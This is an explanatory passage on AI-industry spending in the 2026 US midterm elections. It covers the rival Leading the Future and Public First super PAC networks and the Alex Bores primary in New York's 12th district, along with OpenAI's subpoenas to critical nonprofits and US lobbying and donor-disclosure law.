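Leading the Future's spending is not transparent, even though its donors are named. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, says that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife say they give in a personal capacity, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms while he is one of the largest donors.

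### The dispute over anonymous donors

In spring 2026, soon after the first-quarter filings, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only known donor, and its money could not go to elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from undisclosed donors. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. It also noted that Leading the Future, the group's main opponent, disclosed the donors to its super PAC.

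Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest reply, telling Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs and was the network's largest named individual donor at the time.

Cohen is right that the practice is common. Popular Information's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) found that nonprofits with undisclosed donors had put that much into the 2026 midterms by about two weeks before election day, through gifts to super PACs and direct spending. Public First Action's $15 million is about 1 percent of that total. But this does not answer the complaint that voters cannot judge an advertisement without knowing who paid for it. The sum passing through the nonprofit also almost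 tripled in the quarter after the article appeared.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, and Transformer itself conceded part of it. Disclosure by AI developers helps the public judge whether a system is dangerous, while disclosure by donors helps it detect corruption and judge political messages. A person can want the first without having a view on the second. The better, more practical objection is that a group that asks legislators to distrust companies' private assurances invites the same distrust of its own.

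Some critics see little difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors have given to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors, and names Anthropic alongside OpenAI. The report calls for stronger disclosure rules and, in the longer term, an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. Anthropic answers that the regulation it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself.

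Public Citizen found $737 million in corporate gifts for the 2026 midterms, but *$737 Million* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the figure covers only gifts to super PACs and similar committees. It includes the millions that Andreessen and Horowitz's firm gave to Leading the Future but not Anthropic's $40 million.

### A PAC funded by employees

Anthropic also has a traditional PAC, funded by voluntary gifts from its employees. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have corporate PACs too. Anthropic is allowed to pay its PAC's running costs even if it is a federal contractor. Americans for Responsible Innovation is also allowed to pay the running costs of its own PAC.

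Each employee can give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC can give a federal candidate at most $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a primary and a general election together. The FEC publishes the names of employees who give more than $200 in a year. Two hundred employees would each have to give the maximum to match Amodei's one gift to Public First PAC.

Unlike the super PACs, the PAC may give directly to a candidate's campaign, and its staff may discuss the gift with the candidate. A company that mainly wants a working relationship with a member of Congress may find $5,000 from its PAC more useful than a much larger sum spent on advertisements by a super PAC, which may not coordinate its spending with the campaign.

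## Super PAC spending in New York's 12th district and the 2026 midterms

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry showed how a single-issue super PAC could frighten politicians, and both AI networks copied its methods. Their largest test was the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Together they spent about $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, who lost.

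### The Fairshake model

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, it raises a very large fund, spends it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. The Verge Today (2026) credits Fairshake with defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Representative Katie Porter of California, who was running for the Senate. That is doubtful for Brown, because Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day. Brown returned to the Senate in November 2026.

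Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's super PAC structure as well as its method. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the crypto pattern as one main committee with a separate arm for each party. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, was once the spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake. The rival network, Public First, also has an arm for each party but gets most of its money through a nonprofit.

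Advertisements in this model rarely mention the donors' issue. One ad from Public First's side praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. A super PAC that wants a friendly candidate to win has good reason to talk about whatever the district's voters care about.

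Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that such super PAC spending is partly meant to show other legislators what will happen if they lead a push for AI regulation.

### The race for Bores

Bores, a state legislator and former data scientist, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents. According to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026), Leading the Future opposed his original bill and accepted the modified version that became law in December 2025. The group still ran advertisements against him, the first of which appeared that same month, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

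Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the other side's first response in February. The table continues the count with figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the Los Angeles Times (2026) and tallies made after the vote.

| Date in 2026 | Leading the Future's affiliate, against Bores | Public First's network, for Bores |
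|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| June 21 | More than $7.5 million | More than $7.5 million |
| After the June 23 primary | About $8 million | $13 million to $15 million |

The last figure is a range because Sledge's total from commission records implies about $13.3 million, while a later news tally gave $15 million. Other groups also backed Bores. Counting all of them, Fortune put AI-related spending at about $19 million for him and $8 million against him.

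One attack ad cited the $100,000 that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, spent to help Bores in 2022. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter over another ad that he said made false statements about his past work. Leading the Future's affiliate did not back down, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Public First's side praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act.

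Outside support for Bores also became a liability. At a debate in early June, his opponent Micah Lasher accused him of complaining about one AI company while ignoring the money that Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending to elect him (Fortune, 2026). The billionaire was Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million. Leading the Future made the same argument when critics objected to its spending. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports the group's reply that five super PACs were backing Bores.

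Lasher won. In a concession speech quoted by WYSU (2026), Bores said "the AI oligarchs" had meant to make people afraid but had instead learned "how ready people are to push back".

### What voters could see before they voted

Election law requires a super PAC to report its independent expenditures within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before an election, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours.

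For example, Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported only Bores, filed a report on June 11 covering $55,034 in mailer spending dated June 8 and June 10. The report lists the company paid and the group's total spending on the race so far, $1,665,772.

The report does not list Dream NYC's donors, who appear in regular reports that take longer to come out. Dream NYC's pre-primary report, also filed on June 11, covers gifts only up to June 3. By then the group had spent $1,100,089 in 2026 and had $103,921 left. Its spending total eight days later was about $566,000 higher, so at least $460,000 must have come from new gifts or credit. That was more than a quarter of what the group had spent on the race, and voters could not learn its source before primary day.

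The delay can change what voters believe about a group. Transformer listed an Anthropic employee as Dream NYC's largest donor at the end of March, with $290,000. By late June, its two main backers were the Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, who both worked on AI safety.

Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) complained that New Yorkers would not learn who had funded many super PACs until after the vote. For example, Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First PAC in May became public only in mid-July, with the second-quarter filings.

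Candidates must disclose late donations sooner than super PACs. A campaign has 48 hours to report any gift of $1,000 or more that arrives in the last 20 days before an election. On June 9, the Bores campaign reported gifts from donors including one who worked at the trading firm Jane Street. A super PAC that received $1 million the same week could wait until July to name its donor.

### Coordination

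If a super PAC coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the cost legally counts as a contribution to the candidate. Super PACs may not contribute to candidates at all, so coordinating on a $55,034 mailer would make the whole mailer illegal.

The FEC tests for coordination by looking at who paid for an advertisement, what it contains, and how the campaign and the super PAC behaved. Their behavior is usually the hardest part to prove. That part can be met if the campaign asked for the advertisement, took part in decisions about it, or discussed its own plans with the super PAC in detail. It can also be met if a firm that recently worked for the campaign uses its inside knowledge to make the super PAC's advertisement.

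Supporting the same candidate or relying on the same donors is not enough to establish illegal coordination. In the Utah primary where Public First supported Celeste Maloy, her opponent told the Los Angeles Times that everything the network did felt "very coordinated". One of the network's founders, Chris Stewart, was Maloy's predecessor in Congress. That connection could explain why the network chose her, but a violation would require evidence that someone from her campaign had helped plan the spending.

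Two older complaints illustrate the evidence that accusers look for. One, in the FEC's files, concerned Mondaire Jones's 2020 House campaign in New York, which shared donors and media vendors with a super PAC devoted solely to him. The vendors matter more to the legal test because a shared firm could pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC. The other concerned Dean Phillips's 2024 presidential campaign. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden challenger Dean Phillips hit with ethics complaint over 'illegal' campaign coordination*, a watchdog alleged that an adviser had shaped the campaign's message and then helped launch its super PAC.

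Dream NYC's donors are an example of the weaker kind of evidence. Employees of Anthropic and Jane Street gave to the group, and other employees of the same firms gave to the campaign, as one would expect if people who know each other care about the same issue.

Coordination between a super PAC and a campaign is much harder to prove when the super PAC's vendors are hidden. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed the complaint about Leading the Future's Delaware corporations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that the network's two party arms each sent more than 90 percent of their spending through two of these companies, whose official addresses were mail centers. The complaint is about disclosure, but if the public cannot see which firms made the advertisements, outsiders cannot check whether a campaign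 used the same firms.

Campaigns can also legally tell super PACs what they need by posting it publicly, because the coordination rules mostly exempt information from public sources. For example, if a candidate's website says, "Voters over 60 on the East Side need to see that Jane Smith wrote the AI safety law," a super PAC can make a television advertisement for older East Side viewers. Political staff call this redboxing, because campaigns often put the text in a red box. CBS News' *Dark money in Texas Senate race spurs Talarico complaint to FEC* cites a report that more than a dozen Democratic candidates used the technique in 2026.

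Redboxing weakens the courts' reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt a candidate. When a candidate publishes instructions and a super PAC runs the advertisement she wanted, she has received something close to a contribution, but contribution limits do not apply to it.

### Gifts made directly to Bores

An individual could give Bores $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A candidate who loses the primary must generally return the second contribution, and a reader of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* advised donors to set a reminder to ask for the refund.

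Direct gifts to a campaign are small, but each dollar goes further than one spent by a super PAC. The campaign decides how to use the money, and in the 45 days before a primary, broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest advertising rate, while super PACs pay the market price. Leading the Future's affiliate had spent $120,000 on a single early advertisement against Bores in the country's most expensive media market.

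Transformer counted 56 contributions to Alex Bores from Anthropic employees through early June, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, although OpenAI's president was funding the attacks on him. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave about $357,000, less than a twentieth of what Leading the Future's affiliate spent against him.

Eric Neyman, who urged AI safety donors to support Bores, estimated in late 2025 that a gift to the campaign did about 25 times as much good as a gift to a standard AI safety charity. This comparison depends on how much he thought one member of Congress could achieve. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he guessed that $3,500 would win about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. He also warned that donating could harm donors' careers, because campaigns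 must name everyone who gives more than $200.

### An election commission that could not act

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. In 2026 it had too few members to do so after several departures, including that of a Democratic commissioner whom President Trump fired. CBS News reported that the shortage made the FEC unlikely to act before election day on a complaint about the Texas Senate race. The same shortage affected the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about the AI super PACs.

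The rules stayed in force, and committees still had to file reports. The commission's staff still published them, so journalists could count the spending on Bores almost daily. But the commission could not vote to investigate, impose a fine or issue formal advice on an unclear rule.

A group that breaks the rules in such a year still takes a risk. A later commission can usually pursue a violation for five years, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate ones. A complainant can also sue the commission if it does nothing for 120 days, and can sue the alleged violator directly if the commission then ignores a court's ruling. None of these remedies can affect the election in which the violation happened, so the prospect of a fine in 2029 may not deter a super PAC that mainly wants to win in June.

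### From the primaries to November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, 42 percent of it on the Bores race, according to Sledge's analysis of commission records. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, puts Leading the Future's share of the total at $27.38 million. That leaves about $23 million for Public First, so more than half of its primary money apparently went to one candidate who lost.

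By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future said money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence their views on AI policy. Party loyalty also decides fewer votes in primaries, because the candidates all belong to the same party. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Both explanations probably apply, since Leading the Future also lost money and allies after the Bores race. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million gift after employees protested, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

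Most of the results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated tally published days after the vote. Guardrails Alliance, in the last column, is a smaller super PAC. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June with backing from union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future | Guardrails Alliance |
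|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules | Opposing industry-backed candidates |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million | Roughly $1.5 million to $2.6 million |
| Results | 10 of 17 candidates elected | 41 of 48 elected, with two races uncalled | Helped defeat two candidates and elect one; Bores lost |

Public First's $63 million total is the hardest to confirm. According to Koltai's figures from commission filings, its nonprofit had sent about $24.3 million to the network's super PACs by late October. The rest could include gifts from named donors, late transfers and advertising that the nonprofit bought itself. The nonprofit's share matters for its tax status, because election work is not allowed to be its main activity.

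The range for Guardrails Alliance's spending reflects two readings of the same TechCrunch article. UA.News reports that the group spent a little over $1 million in total on its campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that it spent that much on each. Both men lost, Gomez to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group supported with another $300,000. According to Wimbish, the group had spent $250,000 on its first advertisements in the Bores race.

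Public First could cite the House wins of Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written two of the broadest state AI laws. Leading the Future did worse in close races. Two committees tied to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Leading the Future also backed Flint and North Carolina's Laurie Buckhout, who both lost.

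The two AI networks together still spent less that year than Fairshake, which spent $166 million, or Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

### Whether the money decided races

The networks' high success rates are weak evidence that their spending worked, because they chose whom to support. In July, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held, and that Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. Many of these candidates would have won without help. A Republican who lost in Montana blamed $877,000 in advertisements for his opponent, but he lost by 30 points, a very large gap for that sum to explain by itself. Public First's lower success rate in November could mean that it took more risks in choosing candidates, not that its advertisements were worse.

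The Bores race is not a clean test either, because both sides spent heavily and the side that spent more lost. If each dollar had won as many votes as Neyman thought a direct donation would, the networks' spending would have given Bores a net gain of about 7,500 votes. Super PAC money probably wins fewer votes per dollar than direct donations, especially after the first few million dollars.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Supporters discussing *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* argued that Leading the Future's money had improved his chances, presumably by making him better known. He had entered the race against better-known rivals and was near the top of the polls by June. But he might have risen anyway, and without the attacks Public First would have had less reason to spend so much on him. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

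Even if the attacks defeated Bores, they did not give the seat to an opponent of AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had also co-sponsored AI legislation, and it rejects the idea that the result would scare other candidates away from AI safety.

The November results are even harder to interpret, because Democrats won across the country. Democratic winners in several states had campaigned against data centers, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the results as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, but the poll does not show how many chose a candidate because of AI.

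Candidates did not reliably agree with the super PACs that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The networks may have more influence over bills than over elections. AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote, so an industry group can succeed by persuading a fairly small number of members not to act. If the spending in the Bores race led a few legislators not to introduce a bill, it worked in a way that election results would not show.

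## OpenAI's subpoenas and complaints: what advocacy groups must disclose

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who funded several nonprofits that had criticized it. US law lets most advocacy groups keep their donors' names from the public, so the company used subpoenas in a lawsuit and a complaint to California's political regulator. It asked for much more information than lobbying and tax laws require such groups to report.

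### Seven nonprofits and one lawsuit

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI planned to restructure that business, Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, sued to stop it. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, calling Musk's offer to buy it a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025).

Several nonprofits also opposed the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argued in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven such groups, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025):

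- Encode, which had lobbied for SB 53, California's AI transparency law;
- the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI;
- the Future of Life Institute;
- the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation;
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit;
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had supported a California bill that could have blocked the restructuring.

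A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can send one to a person or organization outside the case without a judge's prior approval.

OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded the groups, but many of its subpoenas also covered every other donor and all documents about OpenAI's restructuring. It asked Encode for all communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for documents on SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, wrote on X that he would gladly have answered a question about Musk, but that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring (Goldman, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's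 AI safety law*, 2025).

### What OpenAI suspected

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company subpoenaed Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring, so Musk might be backing them too. He added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, described a broader aim of finding out whether the groups' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. She accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on the subject.

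The evidence of a link to Musk was weak. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. OpenAI also noticed that the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* recounts that the owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

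Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so the idea that he funds AI safety nonprofits isn't entirely a joke, although a comment in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* treats it as one. The gift gave OpenAI some reason to ask the institute about him, but a ten-year-old donation to one group isn't evidence that he funds the other six.

The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify. If Musk had paid for Encode's lobbying, OpenAI could have found out by asking about Encode's funding, without exposing whom Encode spoke to about the bill. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed to a letter in which OpenAI asked the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. He thought this could have exempted OpenAI from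 the bill's main requirements.

### What the subpoenas cost, and how they ended

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal insurance turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He also had confidential sources to protect, since his report drew on conversations with former OpenAI employees.

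James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that complying with such broad requests would be as expensive as fighting them. He thought the approach might suit a lawsuit between giant companies but was oppressive when aimed at small nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also critical, writing publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Refusing was fairly simple. Under federal rules, the recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, and the other side must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded. Johnston had also avoided handing over most of what OpenAI wanted.

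In late August, a magistrate judge blocked further OpenAI discovery requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

The groups did not stop the restructuring. After a year-and-a-half state investigation, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on October 28 that he had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI then beat Musk at trial, a victory that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) described as recent in May 2026. The verdict left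 OpenAI with little reason to enforce the subpoenas.

### The California complaints

In July 2025, after trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI filed a complaint against the group with the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's lobbying and campaign finance laws. KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* reports that O'Leary alleged multiple violations of the state's Political Reform Act and that the complaint alleged hidden ties to Musk. It is unclear whether the commission acted on the complaint.

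California's disclosure rules cover more lobbying than the federal ones. An outside consultant generally counts as a lobbyist if she earns $2,000 in a month for contacting state officials about bills or regulations, and an employee generally does if she spends a third of her paid time in a month on such contact. Her employer or client must then report every quarter what it paid and which bills it tried to influence. A group with no lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing legislation, including through appeals to the public. If a small coalition spent $8,000 in a quarter on online advertisements asking Californians to call their legislators about an AI bill, it would have to report the spending to the state, but not under federal lobbying law.

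Those reports cover what a group spends but generally not who funds it. So even if the commission had upheld the complaint, OpenAI would probably have learned what CANI spent on the bill but not who its donors were.

OpenAI later filed another complaint, over two proposed ballot measures on AI. In California, a committee that raises $2,000 in a year for or against a ballot measure must register and name everyone who gives it $100 or more. But a donor could give a lobbying group $1 million to support a bill with identical text and stay anonymous.

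### When a group must register in Washington

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee becomes a lobbyist if she is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of her working time on lobbying over three months. Her employer must then register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), these limits rise with inflation every four years and were $14,000 and $3,000 until the end of 2024.

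An organization must register within 45 days of an employee's second lobbying contact, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which dates from July 2023, has a registration in the U.S. Senate database effective September 11 of that year.

Small groups can lobby regularly without appearing there. PauseAI US had an employee in Washington who met congressional staff in 2024, and its lobbying cost about $31,000 including overhead. Spread evenly over the year, that is under $8,000 a quarter, a little more than half the threshold at the time.

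A registered organization files a report within about 20 days of the end of each quarter. Twice a year, the organization and each of its lobbyists must also report their political contributions. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* traces this requirement to a 2007 law. If a lobbyist for an AI safety group gave $500 to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress, she would have to report it.

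Federal lobbying law requires a registrant to name its funders in only one situation. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, an annual review by Congress's auditors, the registrant must identify any affiliated organization that gives more than $5,000 for lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. An AI group would not have to name a grantmaker that pays $500,000 for its lobbying and only reads its progress reports, but it would if the grantmaker's staff also joined a weekly call to decide which senators to approach. The law exempts individual donors, even those who join such calls.

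### One report, line by line

In July 2026 the firm Allegiance Strategies filed a report on its work for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity. The entries below come from the U.S. Senate (2026) database. The line numbers come from the printed form of the firm's previous report, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026).

| Line | Subject | Entry |
|---|---|---|
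| 1–4 | The lobbying firm | Allegiance Strategies, LLC, of Annandale, Virginia |
| 5–6 | Identification numbers | The Senate number combines one for the firm and one for the client |
| 7 | Client | American Security Fund |
| 8 | Period | April 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| 12 | Income from the client | $30,000 |
| 13–14 | Expenses and accounting method | Blank, because only organizations with their own lobbyists fill these in |
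| 15 | General issue | Science and technology |
| 16 | Specific issues | Security of advanced AI research, and about two dozen bills and amendments |
| 17 | Bodies contacted | House and Senate |
| 18 | Lobbyists and their past government jobs | Tyler Deaton, with no past job listed |
| 19 | Interested foreign entities | None |
| 20–28 | Changes to the registration | None |
| 29 | Lobbyists' convictions for crimes such as bribery | None |

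The $30,000 is an estimate to the nearest $10,000, so the true figure could be anywhere from $25,000 to just under $35,000.

Line 16 is less informative than its length suggests. Seven of the bills have 2023 or 2024 in their names. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so these expired in January 2025, more than a year before the quarter began. The firm's report for the previous quarter has the same list, so someone most likely copied the text forward, and the client was probably not paying anyone to lobby on expired bills. Even an accurate list would not show whether the firm supported or opposed each bill, or which legislators it met.

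Other groups' reports are more useful. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (U.S. Senate, 2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists seven bills, several of them on AI chip exports. One of the group's three lobbyists had worked for two senators and the Department of Homeland Security.

A U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey Starr in April for a group with an address in Dover, Delaware, lists risks from "uncontrolled superintelligence" and federal funding for research on controlling AI. The group's six lobbyists include Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman, and two of his former aides. Stewart was lobbying Congress while Public First Action's network, which he co-founded, was spending millions on congressional elections. The disclosure law does not forbid this, and line 18 of the public report lists him as a lobbyist.

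### Why lobbying totals differ

An organization with its own lobbyists must choose one of three methods on line 14. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Method B lets a charity that has made the 501(h) election report the same figure it gives the IRS. Method C uses the tax code's business definitions, which many 501(c)(4)s follow.

| Activity | Method A | Method B | Method C |
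|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a Senate aide to support an AI bill | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Meeting a senior agency official about a federal regulation | Counts | Does not count | Counts only for the highest officials |
| Volunteering testimony to a committee in favor of a bill | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Lobbying a state legislature | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Advertisements urging the public to call Congress about a bill | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

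Suppose a 501(c)(4) spends $40,000 in a quarter on meetings with congressional staff, $25,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, and $35,000 on advertisements with a call to action. It would report $40,000 under Method A and $100,000 under Method C. Two groups that did the same work could therefore report very different totals, so a fair comparison has to begin with the reporting method marked on line 14.

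A 501(c)(4)'s tax return usually doesn't show everything the group spends on lobbying. Form 990 has a line for fees to outside lobbyists, but the pay of employees who lobby is usually counted under salaries. The $501,237 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported on that line for 2024 therefore excludes the cost of any lobbying by its own staff.

Much advocacy is not lobbying under either law. The Midas Project's report on OpenAI and its open letter, which more than 10,000 people signed, addressed a company, not a legislature. The San Francisco Foundation urged California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. That request involved no bill and no federal official. So much of the campaign that drew OpenAI's subpoenas would not have appeared in any federal lobbying total, even if the groups had reported their lobbying accurately.

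### The lobbyists in Nebraska

Each state has its own lobbying register. In Nebraska, a lobbyist registers with the clerk of the legislature, and both the lobbyist and the client file quarterly reports. An extra report is due for any month of the session in which more than $5,000 is received or spent.

The Washington Examiner used these filings to reconstruct the 2026 campaign by Encode and the Secure AI Project. Both groups hired the law firm Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady in early January, and together they had spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. On January 15, a Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would require companies that operate AI chatbots to publish safety plans.

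The sequence suggests the groups helped prepare the bill, but it doesn't prove they started it. The Secure AI Project said elected officials also approach it, interested in supporting AI safety legislation.

State records were much less useful for tracing the original sources of the money. For Encode, the Examiner relied on a 2023 interview and on tax filings. In the interview, Encode's founder said its main funders were the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the filings showed continuing grants from related organizations. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, so the newspaper could only point out that two of the group's leaders used to work at Open Philanthropy.

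### What tax returns show about donors

Most nonprofits above a modest size file Form 990, which anyone can read. Johnston pointed to it when OpenAI suspected him of taking Musk's money. The form can support such a defense because it shows the group's total income, and no donor can have given more than that, but it doesn't identify the donors.

Charities name their large contributors on Schedule B, an attachment to their annual IRS return. A charity generally lists everyone who gave $5,000 or more. If it passes the one-third public support test, it need only list people who gave more than 2 percent of its total contributions, when that is more than $5,000. A charity that passes the test and raised $10 million would have a threshold of $200,000, so it could leave out a donor who gave $150,000. The public copy of Schedule B shows the amounts without the names.

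501(c)(4) groups also used to give the IRS their donors' names. The agency dropped that requirement in 2018 without inviting public comment. Montana and New Jersey sued, and in 2019 a federal judge set the change aside. The IRS then took public comment and adopted the same rule in May 2020. It argued that it did not need the names to administer the tax law and that holding them created a risk of leaks. It had already caused one leak by releasing the unredacted donor list of the National Organization for Marriage, which opposed same-sex marriage. The list reached the group's opponents in 2012, and the government later paid $50,000 to settle the group's lawsuit.

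Critics replied that the IRS had given up an easy way to detect illegal foreign money. No government office now routinely holds a list of who funds Encode or Public First Action.

Some donors can be identified from their own filings, because charities and 501(c)(4)s must name the recipients of their grants. This is how the public knows of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Individuals' tax returns are private, so their gifts can't be traced this way.

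### The constitutional right to keep supporters private

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP from the state, saying it had failed to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to produce records, including the names of its members in Alabama. The NAACP handed over most of the records but withheld the names, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the fine. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The justices held that the state needed a strong enough reason to compel disclosure that would frighten people out of joining, and that it had none. This was true even though private citizens, not the state, would carry out the reprisals.

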